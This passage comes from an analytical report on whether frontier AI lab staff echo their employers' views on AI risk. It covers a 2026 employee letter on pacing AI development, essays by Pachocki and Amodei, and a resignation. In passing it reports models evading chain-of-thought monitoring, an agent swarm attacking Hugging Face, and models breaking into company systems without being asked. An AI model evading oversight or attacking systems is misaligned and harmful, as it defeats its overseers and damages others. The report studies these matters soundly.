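2. Capabilities might then race ahead of people's ability to understand or control the systems.
3. Society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier together.

The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first premise concerns what the companies believe, so the signers based their case partly on their employers' own statements.

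*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can still want the means to carry one out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took roughly this position. He didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

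Pacing also differs from a pause, which stops development for a time. Suppose a measure of AI's ability doubles every four months. In two years it doubles six times, growing 64-fold. If developers pause for six months and then resume at the old speed, it grows about 23-fold over the same two years. If they instead work at half speed throughout, it grows 8-fold. Pacing can therefore hold AI back more than a pause, depending on how much developers slow down and for how long.

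The letter does not specify a speed or any particular tools. One possible tool would let inspectors check how much computing power a company is using to train a model. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI suggested starting with more openness about how companies train their models and use them internally. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wanted rigorous measurements of risk and warned against arbitrary thresholds.

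thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this vagueness was skilful. The letter separates preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, avoids the word "pause", and doesn't spell out the full danger. People who disagree about all three could therefore sign it. That made the letter more useful politically, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer thinks about AI risk.

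### Who wrote it and who signed

It is unclear who drafted the letter. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, but the letter's website credits no individual author. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name but the organisers decided his pseudonym was cooler, which suggests that the signers did not run everything themselves.

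There is also slight evidence that the text changed while it was circulating. Lauren Deason of Meta asked for much more clarity about the "ability to deliberately pace the frontier of AI development", a phrase she put in quotation marks but that doesn't appear in the published statement. She may have been quoting an earlier draft or misremembering. Either way, the word "pace" could have come from a nonprofit, an employee or an executive.

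Many senior people signed the letter, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also signed, as did DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety. So did many of the researchers whose views this history covers, including Barak, Hubinger, Leike, Hatfield-Dodds, Shah and Markov. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest that September, signed too.

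Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter on the day it came out. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Anthropic said its own June research pointed to the need for such tools. Employees of these two companies therefore weren't defying their employers by signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, chose to stay anonymous.

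The letter probably reflects the views of the companies' safety-minded staff more than those of their whole workforces. Andrew Trask, in a calculation that thezvi reproduces, compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn. He found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. More people signed later, and Willison gives a total of 1,324. But most employees at every company did not sign, and some may never have seen the letter.

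### What signers wrote in their own words

Seventy signers had left public comments by the end of launch day, and the number reached 76 the next day. The table below covers the first 70, with four ways of framing the issue:

- Race: competition between companies or countries, or the claim that nobody can slow down alone.
- Loss of control: misaligned AI, or AI that outruns people's ability to understand, oversee or control it.
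- Time for society: institutions or the public are unprepared and need time to adapt.
- Benefits: the good that AI could do.

A comment can fit several of these or none.

| Employer | Comments | Race | Loss of control | Time for society | Benefits | None of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Google | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
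| Meta | 14 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Others | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 21 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 30 |

Some of these comments are hard to classify. For example, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which counts here as loss of control. A second reader would probably classify several comments differently, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

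The OpenAI commenters differ most from the others in how often they mention a race. Nine of the 15 do (60 percent), compared with 12 of the other 55 (22 percent). They were probably not repeating Altman's April principles, which dropped the Charter's worry about racing. They might have had in mind the Charter, the June note's remarks on competition, or their own experience of working at OpenAI.

Comment length may explain part of the gap. Several OpenAI commenters wrote full paragraphs, which leave room for more than one framing, while some of the Anthropic comments are very short, such as Ali Egal's "Think of all we love". Length may also explain why only two of Anthropic's 22 commenters mention loss of control, although Amodei had listed AI that acts against its developers' intentions among his five dangers in January. Still, if the companies' texts strongly shaped what employees wrote,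 the comments should resemble those texts more than they do.

People at the same company also disagreed, especially at OpenAI. Gao wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people must coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore supported having the tools but wanted the United States to keep its edge. Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive.

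Views at Anthropic varied just as widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but considered having the option to slow down a "no-brainer". Both could sign the letter because it didn't require them to agree.

At Google, Swante Scholz worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. DeepMind's 2025 paper had set aside structural risks like this one, so his concern didn't come from the paper's main categories. Robert O'Callahan, another Google signer, explained himself at greater length in his blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the signers he knew were sincere.

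O'Callahan also answered the objection that China would never cooperate. He accepted that verification would be very difficult, but argued that China has its own interest in keeping AI under control. He added that China's leading AI companies currently publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. However, the companies could still train models in secret. He also asked those who want to win the AI race where the finish line is.

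### Echoes in the comments

Wolfe's comment is the clearest match with a company's strategy. He begins by saying that OpenAI wants humans to remain in control of AI development and wants democratic processes, not individual companies, to decide the pace of progress. He then writes, "I strongly agree." This shows that he knew OpenAI's position, but he may have already held this view, and he goes on to give his own reasons, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion within two years.

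Stephanie Chan of Google cited her chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a different purpose. She wrote that many prominent AI leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Her worry came from her own experience, because progress had repeatedly surprised her during ten years in the field. She cited Hassabis to support her case for being able to slow down, and perhaps also to show that a Google employee could respectably hold that position.

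Other comments resembled statements from companies the commenters didn't work for. Walker Smith of Meta wrote that "Hassabis was right" to say we are in the "foothills of the singularity". The phrase is distinctive, and Smith credits Hassabis with it. Teddy Lee's entire comment is that seat belts and speed limits save lives. In June, Altman and Pachocki had used seat belts and traffic laws to explain how society could become more resilient to AI. The comparison is so common that Lee, who works at Anthropic, probably came up with it independently, and an OpenAI employee who used it could have done so too.

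Some of the closest matches in wording are with the letter. Zachary Kenton of Google used its exact words when he wrote that the "option to buy time" would be extremely useful. Song warned that AI could "outpace our ability to understand and govern these systems", which is close to the letter's description of the danger. People who have just read and agreed to sign a statement are likely to reuse its language, so these matches can't show how they talked about risk before they read it.

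The commenters also selected themselves twice, first by signing the letter and then by leaving a comment. The 53 who worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google were about one in 500 of the staff in Trask's count. Someone who thought the letter was foolish had no reason to comment on its website. The sample is therefore useful for finding disagreements among supporters, but not for estimating what most employees think.

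### From the letter to Amodei's essay

Politicians picked up the phrase before Amodei published anything under this title. On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted the companies to agree on a framework immediately, which was more than the employees had requested.

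Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* two days later, during what Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes as an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. His essay gives a technical reason for slowing down that the letter lacks. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out in words before they act. It avoids training them to make that reasoning look good, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it.

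Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line it is trying to keep.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Newer models can do much more without writing out any reasoning at all.

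He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The strongest argument he knew for going quickly was that defenders need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI.

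Pachocki's position grew firmer across his three texts. In June he and Altman wanted the world to be able to slow down "when needed". In July he signed a request for the tools to do so. By September he expected and hoped that slowdowns would happen. But he also wrote in his essay that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not necessarily think the research community should greatly accelerate.

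Amodei published his essay on 12 September, six days after Pachocki's. He linked to Pachocki's essay when he wrote that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei's essay covers most of the letter's points but often goes further.

| Subject | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | A dramatically better future | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, faster growth and a renaissance of democracy |
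| Automated research | Companies believe it could be close | It has been speeding up progress since roughly the summer |
| Main danger | Capabilities accelerate beyond people's understanding or control | The same, plus cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption |
| Evidence | None in particular | The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents |
| Why companies don't slow down | Competition between companies and between countries | Commercial incentives and the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian states |
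| When to slow down | An option for later | Now |
| Who acts first | The US government | Anthropic, which would admit outside evaluators by itself |
| International work | One international effort | Democracies first, then authoritarian governments as far as possible |

The letter and the essay are most alike in how they describe the danger. The signers feared that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and Amodei wrote that it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Together with the essay's title and its link to the letter, this similarity is strong evidence that he reused language he had endorsed by signing.

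The letter probably wasn't the source of Amodei's whole argument, because Anthropic said its June research had already pointed to the need for these tools. The letter also can't explain why he called for a slowdown now, his biggest departure from it. He gave the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

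He also explained why he was asking for this only now. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone in a significant way, and researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Studying those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

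This answer is stronger for alignment research than for other kinds of preparation. Governments could have spent extra time in 2023 writing laws or working out how to verify an agreement, neither of which requires having a dangerous model to study. The July signers asked for those governance tools because nobody had built them.

### Altman's reply and the second essay

"I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote the same weekend, in a post that TheWrap quotes. He called pacing a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right."

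Altman credited the phrase to Amodei, but 330 OpenAI employees had signed a letter with almost the same words in its title by the end of its first day. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the idea was not new to him when he agreed in September. The discussions at OpenAI may have included some of the signatories, who may have influenced him, or he may have raised the subject himself.

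His promise covers only the first of Amodei's three steps. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman endorsed pacing in general, but in that post he didn't say what limits OpenAI would accept, so it contains no promise to slow down that evaluators could check.

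According to TheWrap, some critics of the essay argued that regulation of the kind Amodei proposed would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors. O'Callahan had already rejected this suspicion about the letter's signers, but he was vouching for people he knew, and Amodei has far more money at stake than most of them. The regulation could still reduce a real danger even if it also helped Anthropic.

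In his second essay, dated November 2026, Amodei tried to turn pacing into law. He proposed that AI legislation include five elements:

1. Risk assessments.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Pacing the frontier.

The letter's request concerned automated AI development, so it is closest to the fourth element. By November, "pacing the frontier" was a separate item, and Amodei used the phrase for something broader than what the employees had asked the government to prepare for.

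Amodei also wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed it was possible to build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Carroll had been willing in July to consider an indefinite ban, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic had written that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". The letter was compatible with all three positions, but Amodei's legislation could not be.

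### Meta and xAI

Meta is a useful comparison because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not one of the three who TheWrap reported were calling for a slowdown in September. Sixty-two Meta employees had signed the letter by the end of the first day, including Song; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate "our society might not be ready for".

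OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies thezvi named as endorsing the letter, so the Meta signers probably had less encouragement from their employer. Yet they described the dangers in much the same way as employees elsewhere, and mentioned loss of control more often than any other group in the table. This suggests that researchers can form these views through their own work or from colleagues across the field, without much encouragement from their employer.

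Zuckerberg's absence from TheWrap's list is only weak evidence that he disagreed with them. The signers weren't necessarily asking for a slowdown. Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed, and warned that a badly designed version could do more harm than good.

The situation at xAI was nearly the reverse. Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, but thezvi found the company conspicuously missing from the list of prominent signers. Its employees may have disliked the letter, been afraid to sign it, or not known the people passing it around.

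## Why staff statements match their employer's texts

The case of the Meta employees who signed the July letter suggests that a person can sound like a strategy statement without having learned anything from it. The table below lists five explanations for a match and what we would expect to find if each were true.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
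| Staff learn from the text | Employees change what they say after the company publishes, and those who read the text change most | They were already saying the same thing |
| Selection | Recruits agree with the company before they arrive, and people who disagree leave | Recruits change their views a lot after they arrive |
| Staff wrote the text | The wording turns up earlier in employees' posts or drafts | The company published first, and its authors had not consulted staff |
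| Everyone reads the same evidence | People at rival companies change their views at about the same time, often after an incident | Views depend heavily on the employer |
| Staff limit what they say in public | People are more critical in private, anonymously or after they leave | They say the same things once they have nothing to lose |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. An engineer might join Anthropic because she already fears AI, pick up some of Amodei's phrases at his fortnightly talks, help draft the next policy, and keep quiet about the parts of it she dislikes.

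In the cases above, the best-supported explanation for the match is that staff wrote the texts. DeepMind's safety researchers wrote its main text, and Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy. There is much less evidence that employees got their views from a published text. OpenAI reportedly linked pay to its Charter, but this shows at most that the company tried to teach employees the Charter.

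### Who wants to work there

For the Wired report *What OpenAI Really Wants*, Levy (2023) asked several of OpenAI's top executives whether someone could work there comfortably without believing that AGI was coming and that its arrival would be one of the greatest moments in human history. Most didn't think so, and they wondered why such a person would want the job. OpenAI had about 500 employees at the time.

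This is good evidence of what the executives expected from their colleagues, but it isn't hiring data, and it concerns the importance of AGI more than the danger. Levy noticed that OpenAI's researchers seemed more excited about building AGI than about making it safe. Selection of this kind would give a company many employees who share its confidence in the technology, but it wouldn't explain why they also share its account of the risks.

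People seem to join Anthropic partly because they are worried about AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds moved to another continent to work there because he feared extinction from AI. Mikhail Samin, an outside critic, argues that OpenAI once attracted talented people with its non-profit structure, and that Anthropic now does so by publicly saying what worried people want to hear. He also tells Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics. If he is right on both points, employees already agree with the company when they join and then adopt more of its views from Amodei.

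Selection can make it look as if a text has changed people's minds. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and 40 of them share its view of the risks. It publishes an essay and hires another 100 people, 80 of whom share the view and applied because they liked the essay. Agreement has risen from 40 to 60 percent (120 of 200) only because the essay affected who applied, and nobody has changed their mind. A company that doubles in size within months of publishing, as Anthropic apparently did in 2026, could easily produce this pattern.

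### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox, in a passage that Willison quotes, that she had seen the agreement the company gave departing employees. It barred those who signed from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

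Departing employees also faced pressure to decide quickly. Vox found two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before. But the blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's account of a separation letter, signed by Kwon, which stated in plain language that people had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity.

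Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", Gizmodo reported. Vox then published documents from April 2023 that he had signed for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. According to Business Insider, Piper thought several passages in them gave the company almost arbitrary power. The signature is awkward for Altman, but chief executives sign plenty of legal documents without reading them closely.

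OpenAI later said it was telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and that they were free to criticise the company. This report's only source for that is the summary site Best of AI. Soon after Vox's reports, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report in which one of them, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI.

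These agreements help explain why former employees didn't criticize the company, but they don't explain well why staff repeat its texts. A former employee who fears for her shares will probably say nothing about OpenAI, but she has no reason to repeat the Charter. The agreements may have had little effect on people who still worked there, because former colleagues weren't allowed to tell them what they would have to sign when they left. Because of the agreements, public criticism from before May 2024 is a poor guide to how many former employees disagreed with the company.

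Owning shares can still influence what employees say, but not always in the same direction. An employee who hopes for a successful stock-market listing may not want to alarm investors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) cites critics who suspect the opposite, that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. Knowing that someone owns shares therefore doesn't help much in interpreting what they said, since the money could lead them to play the danger either down or up.

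### Jan Leike at two companies

People who change employers offer a better test. If employees take their views from the company, someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic should gradually come to sound like Anthropic, whereas if selection is the better explanation, they should have sounded like Anthropic before they applied.

Jan Leike's technical views changed very little, since he was optimistic about alignment both at OpenAI in 2022 and at Anthropic in 2026. His opinion of his employer changed in between. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

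These views are consistent, because a problem can be solvable even if a particular company isn't doing enough to solve it. Leike had reason to think OpenAI wasn't doing enough, since his team had reportedly received only a small part of the computing power the company had promised. His move looks like selection, because he seems to have kept his view of the problem and joined a company whose priorities suited it better.

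This is only one case, though, and an unusual one. Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, so he was more likely than most employees to shape what the company said about it. Anthropic's three scenarios were also compatible with almost any view of how difficult that work would be.

Leike made his criticism as he left, which is what we would expect if people hold back criticism while employed. But people also tend to leave soon after becoming convinced that something is wrong. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what he was telling colleagues a year earlier.

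Employees have continued to make accusations after leaving. A researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 objected to its advertising plans and warned that the "erosion of OpenAI's principles" to keep people engaged might already have begun, according to Scripps News. Like the former employees who cited the Charter in court, she judged the company by its own principles.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

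Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote in a series of seven posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports the researcher's view that the workforces at OpenAI and Anthropic were quite different. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and Levy had noticed something similar there three years earlier. The researcher wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly.

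That is a fair summary of Anthropic's reason for existing, and Coxon gave it while explaining why he had quit. As paddo points out, he left over the same argument that Amodei later restated. An employee can therefore know a company's reasoning well, repeat it accurately and still reject it. Anyone who counted only how often staff mention the argument would have mistaken Coxon for someone who agreed with it.

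His move to Anthropic was an example of selection. According to the Greek news site Reporter, he told The Wall Street Journal that he had left OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found the company's efforts sincere, but he had come to think that no company could build AGI responsibly without government action or an industry-wide slowdown.

Coxon is a fairly credible witness about his motives. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI. He volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners", and he thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on.

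Four months is a short time to judge a company of thousands, and he didn't work on safety. His posts were also a prepared statement. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and people who leave with a message usually arrange this kind of timing.

He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". If this is true, companies' published texts understate their leaders' fears, and employees who repeat those texts pass on the milder version.

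Two of Anthropic's senior researchers backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was speaking in a personal capacity.

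Marks came closer than Hubinger to confirming that executives soften their views, because he described a difference by seniority that outsiders would struggle to see. Hubinger confirmed the belief but didn't say that anyone was hiding it, and his earlier published estimates show that he hadn't hidden it himself. Amodei's public estimate of up to 25 percent is also hard to call soft. Coxon may have been thinking of other executives, or of tone, since an executive can state an alarming estimate calmly.

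Borrowing thezvi's description, paddo calls the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal their private beliefs once they see others doing so. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, against about 6 million for Leike's resignation. The blogger thinks the replies made the difference, because senior people confirmed what Coxon had said. This plausibly explains the attention, but it explains Hubinger's statements less well, since he had been publishing such views for years to a much smaller audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also starts from the fact that others had given much the same warning before.

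In Anthropic's official reply, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson and Hubinger could both be right, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still have no adequate plan for superintelligence. But the spokesperson compared Anthropic with other companies, which readers would find more reassuring than Hubinger's comparison with what he thought the problem required.

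City AM reports that Anthropic also pointed to its scaling policy as setting out when to slow development. That describes the early versions better than version 3.0, which no longer obliges the company to pause. The spokesperson added that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". This was narrower than the request in the July letter, which was for ways to pace development itself.

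Hubinger pointed readers to Anthropic's published position while supporting a man who had just quit. In the same exchange, quoted by NDTV, he wrote that the risk from present models was low, but that he was worried about AI improving itself, which "as we have said is happening faster than we thought". He and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether Anthropic was behaving well.

### The same evidence

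Many people in the industry reached similar conclusions that week. Jakub Pachocki published his essay on slowing down two days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei published his four days after. All three worried about AI that improves itself. Amodei's essay and Marks's posts also cited recent cases in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems without being asked. Coxon told Mills that such incidents had made the danger evident.

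If the incidents changed their minds, we don't need a strategy statement to explain why they agree. They worked at rival companies and had just seen the same events. But they had also been reading each other's work, and Amodei linked to Pachocki's essay in his own. Slang passes between companies too. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that many colleagues across the industry now used the words "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach of self-improving AI.

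Hubinger's estimate is not especially unusual outside Anthropic, so someone could arrive at a similar number without working there. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. These questions differ from the one Hubinger was answering, and he gave "more than 10 percent" for a single decade, so he may be considerably more worried than the respondents were.

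People draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere and that many employees at the leading companies had similar views, though he wasn't sure they were a majority. Lambert himself considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and was more concerned about disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

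Employees also work with unreleased models that Lambert can't see, which is partly why Axios took the researchers' warnings seriously. If everyone at Anthropic has watched the same unreleased model misbehave, they may agree with each other and with Amodei, and disagree with outsiders, without any of them having persuaded the others. Comparing companies would not distinguish this from employees learning their views from their employer.

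### Measuring the match

Researchers have measured how closely employees' language matches that of their colleagues, and a similar method could work for strategy statements. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) studied 10.24 million emails that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized US technology firm sent each other over five years. The researchers sorted the words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. They chose categories that mostly reflect style so that two people wouldn't score as similar just because they were fixing the same customer's problem.

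For each employee and month, they worked out what share of the words in the emails the person sent fell into each category. They did the same for the emails the person received. They then compared the two sets of shares with a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If O is the set of outgoing shares, I is the set of incoming shares and M is the average of the two, the formula is:

JS(O, I) = ½ KL(O, M) + ½ KL(I, M)

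KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares is from another. For O and M, it is the sum of each share in O times the base-2 logarithm of that share's ratio to the matching share in M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when O and I are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. The researchers defined an employee's "cultural fit" as the negative logarithm of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a smaller divergence means a better fit.

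Here is an invented example with three categories, which replaces the incoming emails with a company's strategy statement.

| Category | Employee's posts (O) | Company's text (I) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about danger | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Words about competition | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Words about benefits | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Competition adds nothing to either sum, because its share is the same everywhere and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

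- KL(O, M) = 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.40) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.30) = 0.161 − 0.117 = 0.044
- KL(I, M) = 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.40) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.30) = −0.125 + 0.166 = 0.042
- JS(O, I) = half of each, or about 0.043

Suppose that a year later the employee's shares are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The same calculation gives a divergence of about 0.003, so her language is now much closer to the company's. She talks less about danger and more about benefits than before. We can't tell from this number whether she read the text, heard her colleagues talking or got more reassuring results from her own experiments.

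At the firm in the study, new employees' language quickly became more like that of the people they emailed, and on average it reached the firm's usual level of fit by the end of their first year. The firm strongly emphasized hiring people who would fit in, but newcomers still varied widely when they arrived, which left plenty of room for them to adapt.

Fit also went with how careers turned out:

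- Employees with high fit had a 48 percent chance of becoming managers by the end of their third year, 2.7 times the chance of those with low fit.
- Employees with low fit had a 46 percent chance of losing their jobs within three years, four times the chance of those with median fit.
- Those who chose to leave adapted normally at first, then drifted away from their colleagues from about halfway through their time at the firm.

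The researchers were cautious about what caused these patterns, because they had observed only one firm and because a trait such as social skill might affect both a person's language and their career. They also noted that some people hide what they believe at work, although this is tiring and they often end up changing their minds or leaving.

The drift in employees' language before they leave suggests a way to investigate a resignation like Leike's. If the language in his emails had diverged from his colleagues' months before he left, he had probably been detaching from the company for some time. If it hadn't, he either changed his mind suddenly or was very good at hiding his detachment. Outsiders can't check this because the companies hold the emails.

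### Shared words and opposite remedies

A person can use the same words as a company and want the opposite. The invented sentences "Racing is dangerous, so we must stop building" and "Stopping is dangerous, so we must keep racing" each have one word about danger and one about competition, so the divergence between them in the three-category example is 0, a perfect match.

Coxon and Amodei are an example of this. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though paddo thinks they agree only on the diagnosis. Entman's four parts of a frame show where they differ.

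| Part of the frame | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Self-improving AI that could kill everyone | AI that people can no longer understand or control |
| Cause | Companies racing because each distrusts the others | Commercial incentives, and the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian states |
| Judgment | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | A careful company can build AI and still succeed |
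| Remedy | Costly measures, perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | Slower progress, without halting the training of models |

Coxon wanted government action or a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei wanted coordination too. Neither asked one company to stop by itself. They disagreed about how far a slowdown should go and whether Anthropic deserved any trust in the meantime. Coxon wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Counting the words they used would reveal almost none of these similarities and differences.

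A better study would have two people separately read each statement, without knowing who the speaker works for, and record which problem, cause, judgment and remedy it contains. They would then check how often they agreed. This is slow, but a few hundred statements would be manageable.

The study would also need statements from before and after a company published its text, and a comparison group at another company. Suppose 10 percent of Anthropic's researchers divided the dangers of AI into Amodei's five groups before his January 2026 essay and 30 percent did afterwards, while the figure at OpenAI rose from 10 to 20 percent over the same period. Events or ideas that reached both companies might then account for 10 points of Anthropic's 20-point increase, and the essay for the other 10.

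That estimate would be too low if OpenAI's researchers had also read the essay, as many probably had. It would be too high if Anthropic had hired many of the essay's admirers, so the study should follow only people who were there at both times. It should exclude anyone who had commented on a draft, and compare signed statements with anonymous ones to see whether people were holding back. Even then, the study would measure from the wrong date if Amodei's staff had already heard the five dangers at work.
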